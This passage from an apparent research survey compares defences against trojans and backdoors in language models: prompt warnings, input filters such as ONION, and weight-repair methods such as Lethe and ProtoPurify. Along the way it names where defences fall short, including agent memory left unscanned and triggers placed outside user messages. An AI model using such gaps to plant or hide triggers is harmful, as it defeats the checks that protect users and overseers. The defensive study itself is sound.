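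Asking the model to check its own input works less well. *Critical-CoT* (2026) includes a training-free version of its defence that only adds warnings and worked examples to the prompt, telling the model to look for triggers and suspicious reasoning. This version was ineffective against trojans planted by fine-tuning. Because every prompt contained the warning, the model also tended to mistake harmless phrases for triggers.

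### Which text should the filter check?

Unlike an image classifier, which has one input, a language model reads the whole conversation. When it works as an agent, it also reads web pages, the output of programs it runs and notes it saved earlier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that Microsoft's scanner examines the model but not an agent's stored memory. A filter on the user's messages doesn't check that memory either. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that ONION and back-translation miss a trigger elsewhere in the conversation when they check only the user's messages.

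Filtering everything the model reads would close that gap, but it would take more computation and damage more text. An agent may read hundreds of pages for each message from its user, and many of those pages contain code, names and numbers that a filter can't reword without breaking them. ONION would also delete a lot from these pages, because the words it removes by mistake are mostly rare ones.

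### Repairing the model instead

Defences that repair the model change how it responds to the user's text without altering the text or its meaning. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merges its weights with those of the suspect model, which dilutes the trojan. In tests on five language models and eight attacks, including some with topic triggers, it lowered attack success by up to 98%.

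*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoPurify, a method that relies on different trojans changing a model's weights in similar ways. The defender plants various trojans in a model, records how each one changes the weights, and combines the records into a few typical patterns. ProtoPurify then finds the pattern closest to the suspect model and suppresses it in the upper layers. Against six attacks, including topic triggers, it brought attack success below 10%, with a loss of less than 3% on clean inputs. Because the patterns come from trojans the defender has planted, ProtoPurify might miss a trojan that changes the weights in an unfamiliar way, although it held up against adaptive attackers in the paper's own tests.

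Both results are better than anything the text filters achieved against sentence-structure triggers, let alone topic triggers. Both methods also require the model's weights. A customer without the weights could still use one part of Lethe, a step that adds text to the input instead of removing any. It picks out keywords, looks up harmless explanations of them and puts these in the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The 98% figure is for this step combined with weight merging.
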